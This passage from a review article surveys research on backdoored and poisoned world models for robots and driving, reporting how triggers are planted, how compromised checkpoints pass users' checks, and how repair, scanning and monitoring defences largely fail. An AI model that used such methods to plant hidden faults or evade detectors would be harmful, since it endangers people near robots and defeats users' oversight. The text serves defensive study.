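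The attacker in their study supplies recordings of people steering robots but may change only the video frames, within a limit meant to keep the changes hard to see. The attack is meant to leave a robot safe and competent if a developer trains it directly on these recordings, and to cause harm only if a developer feeds the recordings to a world model to generate more data. To prepare the frames, the attacker needs access to the world model's parameters, which an open release provides.

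In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 on simulated household tasks. They gave it altered frames and a harmless instruction, such as putting a toy train in a gift box. The attack succeeded if the generated video showed movements that would carry out a dangerous task instead, such as putting a bomb in the box. For each of nine dangerous objects, they judged 20 videos by eye in each setting. The table gives the average success rate across the objects.

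| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction | Unaltered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the fine-tuning data | 15% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Slightly different | 42% | 26% | 1% |

The averages combine very different results for different objects. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, the attack succeeded in every video involving a gun but in only 5% of those involving a bottle of oil. A developer could protect themselves somewhat by writing specific instructions. The camera position is harder to control because whoever makes the recordings chooses it.

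Watching the generated videos would not reliably catch the problem. In one successful attack, a knife turned into a block of cheese just after the arm picked it up. A reviewer might see the arm handling cheese, as instructed, while a robot that learned the same movements would reach for the knife. Liu and colleagues argue on similar grounds that an audit must test whether the predicted physics and the safety labels are still correct, not just check the quality of the generated video. The guardrail supplied with Cosmos also failed to detect the altered inputs, and it allowed a plain request to pick up a handgun.

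Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot policy on these videos. The videos contained impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and the separate model that converts video into robot movements performed poorly on the new scenes. They call this part a proof of concept. They also made fairly large changes to the frames and expect later attacks to need smaller ones.

They did complete the whole chain in a much simpler setting. They trained policies inside DINO-WM to reach a goal in a small simulated environment with one wall, and altered 5% of the starting images. In the real simulator, the resulting policies performed as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared. The agent then moved toward the bottom right corner and failed the task.

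A second latent model, r2Dreamer, resisted the original attack. Rathbun and colleagues had to alter 25% of the starting states, which is a lot of data for an attacker to control, and also target the model's estimates of future reward. On two simple tasks, the modified attack changed how policies behaved when the trigger was present, without lowering their ordinary performance. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the world model's design.

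Ordinary dataset checks can miss this type of attack. Gu and colleagues poisoned their classifier with wrongly labelled images, which a careful reviewer could have spotted, but here every recording could show a robot doing its job properly. Liu and colleagues recommend attaching provenance information to generated rollouts as well as to original recordings. That would let a developer who later distrusts a supplier find the synthetic data that came from that supplier's recordings.

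### Poisoned adaptation data

Hu and colleagues studied a user who starts from a clean world model and periodically fine-tunes it on recordings from their own robot. An attacker can tamper with those recordings, for example through a compromised logging system. In the main experiments, TD-MPC2 first learned from a million clean transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. It then trained on 5,000 new transitions, and the attacker could change the recorded next state in at most 500 of them.

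The attack lowered performance on all twelve simulated tasks, by between about 4% and 25%. The largest fall was for a simulated running dog, whose average score dropped from 637 to 478. On two tasks, however, random changes to the data did at least as much damage as the attack. On the object-pushing task, they lowered the score by 17%, compared with 8% for the attack. The attack is therefore less impressive on some tasks than the average suggests, but a faulty sensor or a bug in the logging software could also do similar harm without an attacker.

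Hu and colleagues tried to detect the tampering by comparing each new transition with the original model's prediction. They had designed the changes to be about as large as the model's normal errors. On the two tasks for which they report results, the detector did little better than guessing, scoring 0.51 on the pushing task and 0.52 on a walking task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With more aggressive changes, the score on the pushing task rose to 0.86. They don't claim that stronger detectors would fail. They also found that mixing the same number of poisoned transitions into a larger set of clean ones weakened the attack.

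A user could compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with what happens, but only once the robot is already acting on those predictions. On the pushing task, the poisoned model's relative error was about 17%, against 8% for the clean model, which is a clear warning. On the walking task, the error rose only from about 9% to 11%.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who could replace the model itself. On the walking task, replacing the model lowered the score by 65%, while poisoning the data lowered it by 11%. Replacing the model did more harm on eleven of the twelve tasks. The exception was a soccer task, where poisoning the data lowered the score by 14% and replacing the model lowered it by 10%. A publisher has the same power as this attacker because it controls every parameter before the user downloads the file. On this evidence, a bad checkpoint is a greater risk to users than tampering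 with a tenth of their own adaptation data, though a good checkpoint doesn't make the adapted model safe.

### Physical consequences

Systems without world models can also pose this physical risk. A car that misreads a stop sign can kill someone, and *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) warns that backdoors in robots controlled by language models can have direct physical effects. A world model that only generates video game scenes does not pose this risk.

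In practice, there is more time to intervene when a language model writes software than when a robot plans with a world model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* suggests that a coding agent could submit a risky change with evidence that it meets the security rules, so that a person or program can check it before it takes effect. A robot that replans several times a second can't wait for a person to approve each movement, so any check has to be automatic and fast, such as a limit on speed or force.

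How much physical harm these faults would cause is still uncertain. Rathbun et al. and Hu et al. trained and tested their policies in simulation. Gu et al. tried their backdoor on a real stop sign, but made sure no cars were nearby.

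## Can a compromised world model pass the tests a user would run?

A compromised world model can pass the tests a user would run, at least in simulation. The most direct evidence comes from Riaño and colleagues, who built backdoored checkpoints, planned with them or trained policies in them as an unsuspecting user would, and compared the results with and without the trigger.

The attacker in their study alters the checkpoint's weights once, before release, and then loses access. The user picks the task, supplies the goal or reward, gathers the data, runs the controller and decides how to test it. The trigger does not appear in anything the user sees before deployment.

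The attacker still has to know in advance what kind of robot the user has, because the attack steers it towards one particular action, such as a fixed command to every joint. They also have to know whether the user will plan with the model or train a policy in it, because each use needs a different attack. Someone also has to get the trigger in front of the camera later.

### Results on eight tasks

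For planning, Riaño and colleagues used LeWorldModel on the same four simulated tasks as Maes and colleagues: Reacher (the two-jointed arm), TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube. For policy training, they used DreamerV3 with simulated bodies that walk or run. From each DreamerV3 training run, they kept the policy version that scored best on ordinary inputs, as most users would.

The planning scores below are success rates. The policy scores are returns, meaning the total reward in an episode. "Clean" models have no backdoor.

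| Task | Clean model | Compromised model, no trigger | Compromised model, trigger present | Control: clean model without and with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81% | 78% | 10.7% | 81% → 52% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 87% → 87% |
| Push-T | 90% | 82% | 1.3% | 96% → 94% |
| Cube | 72% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 68% → 60% |
| Walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 | 940 → 940 |
| Cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 | 887 → 875 |
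| Quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 | 591 → 585 |
| Walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 | 579 → 540 |

The controls in the last column come from clean models that the researchers had fine-tuned slightly further, so these models' scores without the trigger differ from those in the first column.

Walker walk is the clearest case. The policy trained in the compromised model scored 961, slightly more than the clean one, and a user would have had no reason to reject it. When the trigger appeared, its return fell to 42. The same trigger did not affect the clean control.

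On Reacher, the compromised model succeeded 78% of the time without the trigger and the clean model 81%, a difference well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about nine points. The trigger, a red patch in the camera image, cut the compromised model's success to 10.7%, but it also cut the clean model's to 52%, so some of the compromised model's fall is probably the ordinary effect of a strange object in view. The direction of the arm's movements is stronger evidence of the attack. Riaño and colleagues scored how closely each action matched the attacker's chosen direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. With the patch in view, the compromised model scored 0.95 and clean models scored about 0.

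On the other seven tasks, the trigger had little effect on clean models. The largest losses were eight percentage points on Cube and about 7% of the return on Walker run.

Changing the task did not protect the user. For Walker run, the attacker had prepared the model for walking and the user trained a policy to run, but the return still fell from 445 to 40. The attacker lost some precision, since four of the six joints followed the intended command and the other two moved the opposite way. Changing the planner's settings didn't help much either. On Reacher, the researchers varied how many candidate plans the planner compared, how many it kept and how many rounds it searched. In every configuration, at least 81% of the actions taken with the patch in view closely matched the attacker's direction.

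The trigger's effect was also brief. In one Reacher test, the patch was visible only from step 100 to step 199. The arm behaved normally before the patch appeared, followed the attacker's direction while it was visible, and completed its task after it disappeared.

A user had the best chance of noticing a problem on Quadruped walk. Even without the trigger, the return dropped from 697 to 519, so the compromised model kept only 74% of the clean performance. A user who knew that a sound model should score around 700 would have good reason to investigate. But many users wouldn't know that, and the clean model in the control run scored only 591.

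Push-T shows a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the publisher advertises a 90% success rate and the user runs 50 episodes, as Riaño and colleagues did for each trained model. A sound model with a true rate of 90% would score 82% or worse in about 6% of such tests, so a score of 82% would be weak evidence that someone had tampered with the file.

### The checks on clean data

A user might check several things before deployment, including task success. If the model has a decoder, as DreamerV3 does, the user can also test its predictions directly.

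A reconstruction test encodes a camera image, decodes it and measures how far the result is from the original. A one-step prediction test gives the model the current state and an action, then compares the predicted next frame with the real one. Users can also compare the latent state the model predicted with the one it computes after seeing the new frame. Researchers measure this gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

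Riaño and colleagues ran these checks on four compromised models and seven clean ones that they had trained independently. The table gives the median for each group, with the interquartile range in brackets. Lower values are better on every measure.

| Check on clean data | Four compromised models | Seven clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (thousandths) | 1.026 (0.896–1.789) | 0.865 (0.764–0.945) |
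| One-step prediction error (thousandths) | 2.258 (1.963–3.644) | 2.010 (1.781–2.166) |
| Gap between predicted and observed latent state | 19.36 (17.31–25.15) | 17.24 (15.76–18.28) |

Three of the four compromised models fell within the range of the clean models on every measure, and the fourth was clearly abnormal.

The compromised models in the table have a worse median on every line, and each of those medians lies above the middle half of the clean models. So the backdoors did slightly affect ordinary predictions. But a user with a single checkpoint can't tell whether a reconstruction error of 0.001 is high. Seeing the difference takes several clean models of the same design, and a laboratory that could train seven of them would have little need to download one.

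I don't read much into the one failure in four, because four checkpoints are too few to estimate how often a backdoor escapes notice. If each checkpoint has the same chance of passing, three passes out of four are compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A competent attacker could also run the same checks before release and publish only a checkpoint that passed.

Longer predictions might be a better test. Over seven steps, the compromised model drifted only slightly further than its clean counterpart, and a user could not have interpreted the difference without the clean model for comparison. The gap was larger in policy training. With 15-step rollouts, the policy scored 928 in the compromised model and 959 in the clean one. With 25-step rollouts, it scored 659 and 899. Riaño and colleagues note that long rollouts amplify the effect of the tampering. These are single comparisons,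 so they are only weak evidence that this check would work, and the user would again need to know what a sound model scores.

Making a trigger less conspicuous may also make the attack easier to detect, because it can lower clean success. On Reacher, clean success stayed between 74% and 81% when the trigger was a blue tint over the whole image, a change to the arm's colour or a pattern of visual noise. With a much fainter noise pattern, it averaged 45% and varied widely between training runs.

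### What 1,000 successful trials would show

Suppose a user runs a robot arm through 1,000 independent trials and it never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest failure rate that still gives a flawless run at least 5% of the time is:

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$

The user can therefore say with 95% confidence that the arm fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but only under conditions like those in the trials.

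Suppose the arm always fails when it sees a certain red patch, and that such a patch turns up by chance in one ordinary scene in 100,000. In 1,000 trials, the user has about a 1% chance of encountering the patch at least once. They would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance. The patch adds only 0.001% to the failure rate in ordinary scenes, so the 0.3% limit is still correct. But after deployment, an attacker can make the arm fail as often as they like by holding up the patch.

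In real tests, even a clean model fails some episodes, which helps the attacker. The compromised Reacher model failed in about 22% of ordinary episodes, and the clean one in 19%. If the trigger appeared by accident in one test episode, the user would see one more failure among many and probably not look into it.

### Agents that come with a controller

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a user who reuses the publisher's controller along with the compromised world model, instead of training a new controller. Because the controller was fixed before the attack, the attacker knows exactly which actor or planner will use the model's predictions and can tailor the model to it. This makes the attack easier than the one Riaño and colleagues studied, but the situation is realistic when a publisher releases a complete agent.

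The experiments tested TD-MPC2, which plans, and DreamerV3 and r2Dreamer, which use trained actors. They used two tasks from each of four simulated benchmarks, which include robot arms and a model of human muscles. TD-MPC2 ran on only three of the four benchmarks. The trigger was a magenta ball that the simulator drew into the scene, so the agent saw it through its normal camera. The ball was visible for about 16% of each episode.

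Without the ball, the compromised agents kept at least 98.8% of the clean agents' return, averaged over pairs of tasks. The loss on a single task could be larger. On a task that involves spinning an object, the compromised DreamerV3 agent scored 663 against the clean agent's 679, or 97.6%. Few users would notice a loss that small.

Some compromised agents did better than the clean ones. On the RoboDesk benchmark, TD-MPC2 scored 398 with the backdoor and 313 without it. The most likely explanation is that the attackers started from the clean agent and trained it for another 150,000 steps. If so, the extra training may have masked some of the backdoor's damage, and the 98.8% may be slightly too high.

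The ball's effect depended heavily on the agent. On RoboDesk, it cut r2Dreamer's success rate by 90% but TD-MPC2's by only 6%. One reason is that TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent observations, so it mostly recovered once the ball had gone. When the ball stayed in view for a whole episode of the spinning task, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8% of its return, compared with about 18% when the ball appeared briefly in the middle of the episode.

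DreamerV3 and r2Dreamer carry memory from step to step, and they often kept following the attacker's action after the ball disappeared. This would make an accident harder to investigate, since the camera image at the moment of failure might show nothing unusual. An investigator would have to search earlier footage for a cause.

Huang and colleagues ran only ten episodes per condition, so small differences mean little. On two of the benchmarks, the clean r2Dreamer agent's success rate also fell by 20% or 25% when the ball appeared. The 6% fall may therefore not be meaningful, but the 90% fall is too large to dismiss.

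### A driving model that loses sight of a rider

In the two studies above, the attacker alters the model itself. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) considers an attacker who can only tamper with some of the footage a developer uses for fine-tuning. A publisher attacked this way could release a compromised checkpoint without knowing it.

They worked with VaViM, an open video model for driving, and VaVAM, a module that uses VaViM's internal predictions to choose the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow. After they fine-tuned VaViM on data in which 5% of the clips were poisoned, it tended to predict that this rider would vanish and leave a clear road. They then trained VaVAM on clean data only.

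| | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of generated video from real video (lower is better) | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Path error in ordinary scenes (lower is better) | 37.2 | 33.8 |
| Rider missing from all predicted frames | 18.8% | 92.5% |
| Path continues when the car should slow or stop | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both failures together | 12.5% | 86.2% |

A developer who compared the models on the first two lines would have chosen the poisoned one. The attack should not improve a model, so the difference is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

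Even the clean model lost the rider in nearly one case in five, perhaps partly because the researchers had edited the riders into the footage. So a developer who saw a rider vanish during testing could easily blame the model's general unreliability.

The poisoned model also erased a similar rider in blue 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9% of the time. Both rates are well above the clean model's 18.8% for the yellow rider, although the clean model's rates for blue riders and yellow bicycles could be different. A developer who tested the model on many kinds of rider might notice that too many were disappearing, even without guessing the trigger, but an average over ordinary driving scenes would hide this.

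Shuai and colleagues tested one driving system with one type of trigger. They compared the system's predicted paths with what the car should have done, but did not let the system drive, even in simulation. The size of their test set is unclear. An appendix lists 28 validation clips for the attack, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%.

### How far these results reach

None of the three studies used a physical robot or car. Riaño and colleagues added most of their triggers to the camera image digitally and did not try printing one and filming it. Huang and colleagues placed their ball inside the simulated scene, which is closer to a real attack, but they list changing light and moving objects as untested. The ball's position affected the attack even in simulation, and an attacker in a real kitchen would have less control over it. On a drawer-opening task, the ball cut r2Dreamer's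 success rate by 100% in its original position and by 67% to 100% when moved two centimetres, depending on the direction.

The models were also small compared with the largest Cosmos models. Huang and colleagues say they did not test much larger ones because training and evaluating them costs too much. It is hard to guess whether a larger model would be easier or harder to compromise. It may have more room to store a hidden behaviour without disturbing its other behaviour, but an attacker would also need more computing power to install the hidden behaviour and check that it works.

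The success rates of the three attacks aren't comparable because the studies used different setups. Riaño and colleagues let the user train a new controller, Huang and colleagues kept the controller fixed, and Shuai and colleagues gave the attacker only a share of the data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the related point that a cap on the share of poisoned data and a cap on changes to pixels restrict different resources, so they don't measure attack strength on a common scale.

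All three studies describe attacks that their researchers built, and none reports a backdoored world model in real use. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that the scanners on model hubs don't examine how a model behaves when it runs, so they would be unlikely to catch one. A user who ran the usual clean-data tests could easily miss the backdoor too. The lack of a reported case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

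## Can a user find or remove a hidden fault after download?

A user who can't rule out a backdoor might try to make the checkpoint safe anyway. Researchers have tried three kinds of defence on compromised world models:

- Repair changes the model before use, by training it further or deleting parts of it. The user needs clean data and enough computing power to train the model.
- Scanning looks for signs of a backdoor in the checkpoint and leaves it unchanged. The user needs some clean images and a good guess about how the backdoor works.
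- Monitoring checks each camera image while the robot is running. The user needs spare computing power at every step, and something safe for the robot to do when the alarm goes off.

Riaño and colleagues tested all three without showing the defender the trigger. They left out defences that need examples of the trigger or a clean copy of the same model, since a downstream user would have neither.

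### Repairing the checkpoint

They tried four repairs. Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to overwrite the backdoor. Fine-pruning deletes the units in the predictor that are least active on clean data, on the theory that the backdoor sits there, and then fine-tunes the model. Adversarial pruning disturbs the units slightly and deletes those where a disturbance does the most harm. Distillation briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

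The table shows results for planning on Reacher and policy training on Walker walk. "Steps hijacked" is the share of steps with the trigger in view where the action closely matched the attacker's chosen direction.

| Repair | Reacher success, no trigger | Reacher success, trigger | Reacher steps hijacked | Walker return, no trigger | Walker return, trigger | Walker steps hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
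| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95% | 961 | 42 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39% | 946 | 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 82% | 7% | 39% | 947 | 42 | 100% |
| Adversarial pruning, 10% | 80% | 3% | 86% | 564 | 10 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 77% | 5% | 62% | 920 | 22 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% | 16% | 23% | 197 | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | 67% | 5% | 27% | 953 | 42 | 100% |

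On Reacher, fine-tuning cut the share of hijacked steps from 95% to 39%, so the arm no longer moved consistently where the attacker wanted. But with the trigger in view, it reached its goal in only 8% of episodes, slightly fewer than before the repair. The patch alone cuts a clean model's success to 52%, so a complete repair should have raised success to about that level, not 81%.

Riaño and colleagues stress that at least 27% of steps remained hijacked after every repair that involved fine-tuning. This is less alarming than it sounds. They counted a step as hijacked if the cosine between the action and the attacker's direction was above 0.8, which allows an angle of about 37 degrees on either side. If a two-joint arm chose its directions at random, the share of steps that qualified would be:

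$\frac{2 \arccos(0.8)}{360^\circ} \approx 0.20$

This baseline is rough because the arm's real movements aren't random. Still, much of the 27% left after distillation could be coincidence, while the 39% left after fine-tuning is harder to explain as coincidence.

The repairs did even less for a user who trained a new policy in the repaired model. On Walker, every step with the trigger in view remained hijacked after fine-tuning, fine-pruning or distillation. Adversarial pruning stopped the hijacking, but the return with the trigger stayed at 22 or below. Deleting 10% of the units hurt ordinary walking far more than deleting 20% did, probably because the results vary a lot from run to run.

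Riaño and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does little to correct the fault because the clean training images don't lead to the part of latent space where the attacker altered the dynamics. Fine-tuning reduces errors on those images, which a compromised model already predicts well. Pruning assumes that a few units hold the backdoor, as they may in a classifier. In these world models, the fault is spread across the encoder and the dynamics, and the user's own controller then amplifies it.

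The encoder might be a better target. In a version of the DreamerV3 attack that did not redirect the encoder's output, the trigger had almost no effect. The return was 952 without the trigger and 942 with it. But a user who replaced the encoder would also have to retrain everything that uses its latent states, which is most of what they downloaded.

### Stronger repairs

How much fine-tuning changes a model depends largely on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Riaño and colleagues raised it from a mild 0.0001 to 10 and then 30 times that value, and fine-tuned clean models the same way for comparison. Each cell shows the Walker return first without the trigger, then with it.

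| Learning rate | Clean data | Compromised model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Full set | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| 10 times higher | Full set | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| 30 times higher | Full set | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Mild | Limited | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| 10 times higher | Limited | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| 30 times higher | Limited | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

Judging by the return, the most drastic update on the full dataset removed the fault. The policy did about equally well with and without the trigger, but its return was only about two-thirds of the original 961. (The paper's text swaps the returns with and without the trigger, giving 670 as the return without it.) With limited data, the same update ruined both models.

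A user would see much less than this table shows. Someone who fine-tuned the compromised model mildly would measure a return of 952 and see no reason to go further. They would also have to decide how drastically to update the model without knowing whether it was compromised. The update that repaired the compromised model cut the clean model's return to 156, so a user who applied it as a precaution could ruin a sound checkpoint. The clean model's much worse result is odd, and another run might come out quite differently, since the table gives no measure of variation.

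Huang and colleagues adapted three defences and tested them on a compromised DreamerV3 agent, which comes with its own controller and had the task of spinning an object. The defences were fine-pruning, SHINE and Neural Cleanse. SHINE, designed for trained policies, looks for the features that seem to explain suspicious decisions and retrains the agent to depend on them less. Neural Cleanse, designed for classifiers, searches for a possible trigger, and the adapted version then filters inputs that resemble that trigger.

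The last two columns show how far the agent's actions were from the attacker's chosen action. Zero is an exact match, and an agent without a backdoor scored about 0.92.

| Defence | Return without the ball | Return lost when the ball appears | Distance while the ball is visible | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 50% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-pruning, 5% | 646 | 31% | 0.025 | 0.395 |
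| Fine-pruning, 15% | 614 | 28% | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438 | 54% | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 653 | 50% | 0.019 | 0.007 |

Fine-pruning helped somewhat. It did almost nothing while the ball was in view, but afterwards it made the agent much less likely to keep following the attacker's action. Based on these figures, pruning 5% of the units raised the return in episodes with the ball from about 325 to about 444, and pruning 15% brought no further gain. SHINE reduced the agent's ordinary return by a third and left the backdoor intact. With ten episodes per condition on a single task, these results can't rank the defences, but they don't support the idea that a defence for classifiers needs only minor changes to work on a world model.

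### Scanning for a trigger

A scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from the checkpoint. Neural Cleanse originally did this for image classifiers. For each possible label, it searched for a small pattern that pushes other images towards that label. An unusually small pattern for one label suggests a backdoor. A robot's controller has no short list of labels to work through, because a joint can move by any amount within its range.

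Riaño and colleagues therefore adapted DECREE, a scanner for image encoders. Their backdoor gathers triggered images around one point in latent space, so the scanner searches for a small change that gathers a batch of different clean images in the same way. It then scores how tightly the resulting latent states cluster.

The search worked when the researchers gave the scanner the point the attacker had chosen. Compromised models then scored between 0.51 and 0.89 and clean ones between 0.03 and 0.20, so a threshold would separate them. A user doesn't know that point, and without it compromised models scored between 0.66 and 0.95 and clean ones between 0.28 and 0.95. Because these ranges overlap, no threshold would separate all the compromised models from the clean ones.

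The score ranges for clean and compromised models overlap so much that a high score is weak evidence of a backdoor. To catch every compromised model in the test, a user would have to flag anything scoring 0.66 or more, which would include some clean models. A score of 0.4 would be mildly reassuring, since only clean models scored that low, but the test covered only one type of backdoor. Parmar's checklist requires zero detected backdoors, and a compromised model could meet that standard if a scanner like this missed its backdoor.

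### Monitoring the camera

Monitoring checks the robot's inputs during use. Riaño and colleagues adapted a method called STRIP, which blends the current camera image with several clean images and compares the controller's actions across the blends. With an ordinary image, the actions should differ because each blend shows a different scene. If a trigger survives the blending and controls the robot, the actions stay the same.

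They made eight blends, each containing half of the current image $x$ and half of a clean image $b_i$. They then planned from each blend and averaged the similarity between the first actions $a_1$ of every pair of plans:

$\tilde{x}_i = 0.5x + 0.5b_i$

$s(x) = \frac{1}{8 \times 7} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\left(a_1(\tilde{x}_i), a_1(\tilde{x}_j)\right)$

A score near 1 suggests a trigger. The researchers used the AUC, or "area under the curve", to measure how well the score separated images with the trigger from images without it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

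The AUC was 1.00 for the red patch but only 0.72 for a pattern of faint noise over the whole image. At 0.72, the detector would put 28 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Blending had diluted the noise too much for it to still control the planner.

A user also can't predict the number of false alarms from an AUC, because that number depends on the threshold they choose. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, the robot would have 360 false alarms an hour.

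The method is slow as well. The planner for LeWorldModel compares 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, which takes 9,000 rollouts per decision. Planning from the original image and eight blends takes 81,000 rollouts. Riaño and colleagues judged this impractical for real-time control and tried comparing the encoder's outputs instead, which needs no planning. That version took much less computation and scored 1.00 on both triggers. However, an attack adapted to this detector made it perform no better than chance and still hijacked the robot.

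Parmar suggests watching for unusual latent states during use. This could catch some faults, but it may be a poor defence against the backdoor that Riaño and colleagues built. Their backdoor sends triggered images to an average of ordinary latent states. They did not test such a monitor.

### What happens after the alarm

A robot has to do something at every step, even if that means holding still, whereas the operator of an image classifier can set a suspicious photo aside for a person to check. A robot arm on a workbench can probably stop safely, but a walking robot may fall over if it freezes, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway endangers everyone behind it. So even a perfect detector needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect world model. If the fallback is to stop, an attacker can still halt the robot by showing it the trigger.

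Comparing predictions with real camera images reveals a fault only after the robot has carried out the first bad action. A user who trains a policy in imagination can't make this comparison during training, because there are no real images of the imagined future.

An agent with memory, such as DreamerV3, can keep taking the attacker's chosen action after the trigger has gone. Ignoring the images that contain the trigger would help only if the monitor caught them before they entered the agent's memory. Otherwise the user would need to reset that memory, which would also erase everything else the robot had stored there.

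### The Foundry Problem

Parmar argues that defects from pretraining "cannot be reliably remediated by downstream fine-tuning or safety post-processing", and calls this the Foundry Problem. Elsewhere in the same preprint he states the claim more strongly, without the word "reliably".

*The Foundry Problem* (2026), a Stanford Law School blog post, compares pretraining to casting metal, where a flaw in the casting is there before anyone downstream touches the part. The post is a legal argument about who should be liable for such flaws and contains no experiments. It defines representational risk as one "that cannot be remediated by downstream actors". This definition excludes any fault that a user manages to repair, so it is not evidence that repair fails. The post also says that users cannot fix these defects "without access to and control over the base model", but someone who has downloaded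 open weights arguably has both.

Parmar uses the same term for something measurable in principle:

$R(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[D_{TV}\left(P^*(\cdot \mid s,a),\; P_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$

Here $P^*$ gives the true probabilities of what happens after action $a$ in state $s$, $P_\theta$ gives the model's, and $D$ is the mix of situations the robot meets. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P^*$ and $P_\theta$ give to the same event. If a gripper drops a wet glass 30% of the time and the model predicts 10%, the distance is 0.2. Representational risk is the average of this distance over $D$.

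The average depends heavily on where the robot works. Suppose a driving model has a distance of 0.02 on dry roads and 0.4 on wet ones. If 1% of its training footage showed wet roads, its risk on that footage is about 0.024. In a city where half the roads are wet, its risk is 0.21. Parmar identifies the Foundry Problem with this kind of gap between training and deployment, and argues that fine-tuning can't close it because no dataset covers every rare situation.

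No dataset covers every rare situation, but that means only that some faults will remain. A developer who knows that the model is bad on wet roads can film wet roads. The same argument would apply to pretraining data.

His measure also captures backdoors poorly. The distance cannot exceed 1, so a trigger that appears in one in 100,000 ordinary scenes adds at most 0.00001 to the average. A compromised model could therefore have a very low representational risk unless $D$ allows for an attacker who shows the trigger on purpose.

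Parmar's own fine-tuning experiment doesn't test the claim. He trained a small network to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input, which reduced their immediate effect on the latent state by 59.5%. But the network started with random weights, so it had no pretrained fault to repair.

The repairs that Riaño and colleagues tried are better evidence, and they support the claim that nobody downstream can reliably repair such a fault. Ordinary fine-tuning left the Walker backdoor fully working, and no measurement available to the user would have revealed this. But one drastic update did remove the triggered failure, so saying that nobody downstream can repair such a fault at all would be too strong.

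In both sets of experiments, researchers planted faults in small models by training them on images containing a trigger. A fault learned from millions of hours of video might be harder to remove. An accidental fault might also be easier to fix, because nobody designed it to stay hidden, and the owner of a robot that keeps dropping wet glasses can tell what data to collect. The backdoor results are weak evidence about how well such repairs would work.

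### Theoretical limits on detection

Better scanners may well appear, but they will face some mathematical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The construction works for any classifier, but someone who reads the parameters might notice the signature check.

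Another of their results is more relevant to a downstream user, who can read the parameters. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Even a tester with every parameter and all the training data could not distinguish the result from an honestly trained model without solving a problem believed to be intractable. Depending on the construction, that problem is finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice or a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. An auditor who confirmed the data and the code would miss this backdoor unless they also controlled the randomness.

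The proof for this case covers simple networks with random hidden features, which are very different from DreamerV3. Both results concern classifiers trained on labelled examples, and neither automatically extends to a model that predicts latent states. They also show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. For example, the version of STRIP that needs less computation caught the standard attack by Riaño and colleagues every time. Theorists are still debating how this work relates to the backdoors that attackers install in practice, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) are among the latest contributions.

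A user might not need to find a backdoor in order to neutralise it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function of the input. In that case, for any random $r$:

$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$

For a suspect input $x$, the user picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x + r$ and $r$ instead of on $x$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs looks random by itself, so neither is likely to contain the trigger, and the user can get the right answer without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

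Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that they could clean individual answers in this way when the true function is close to linear or polynomial. They could also remove every backdoor from a model at once, using a method that needs more resources, if a few strong wave-like components describe most of the true function.

For a robot, this would be more useful than an alarm, because the controller gets an answer it can act on. But physical outcomes often change abruptly. A slightly looser grip can make the gripper drop a cup, and a simple polynomial describes that kind of jump badly.

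## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

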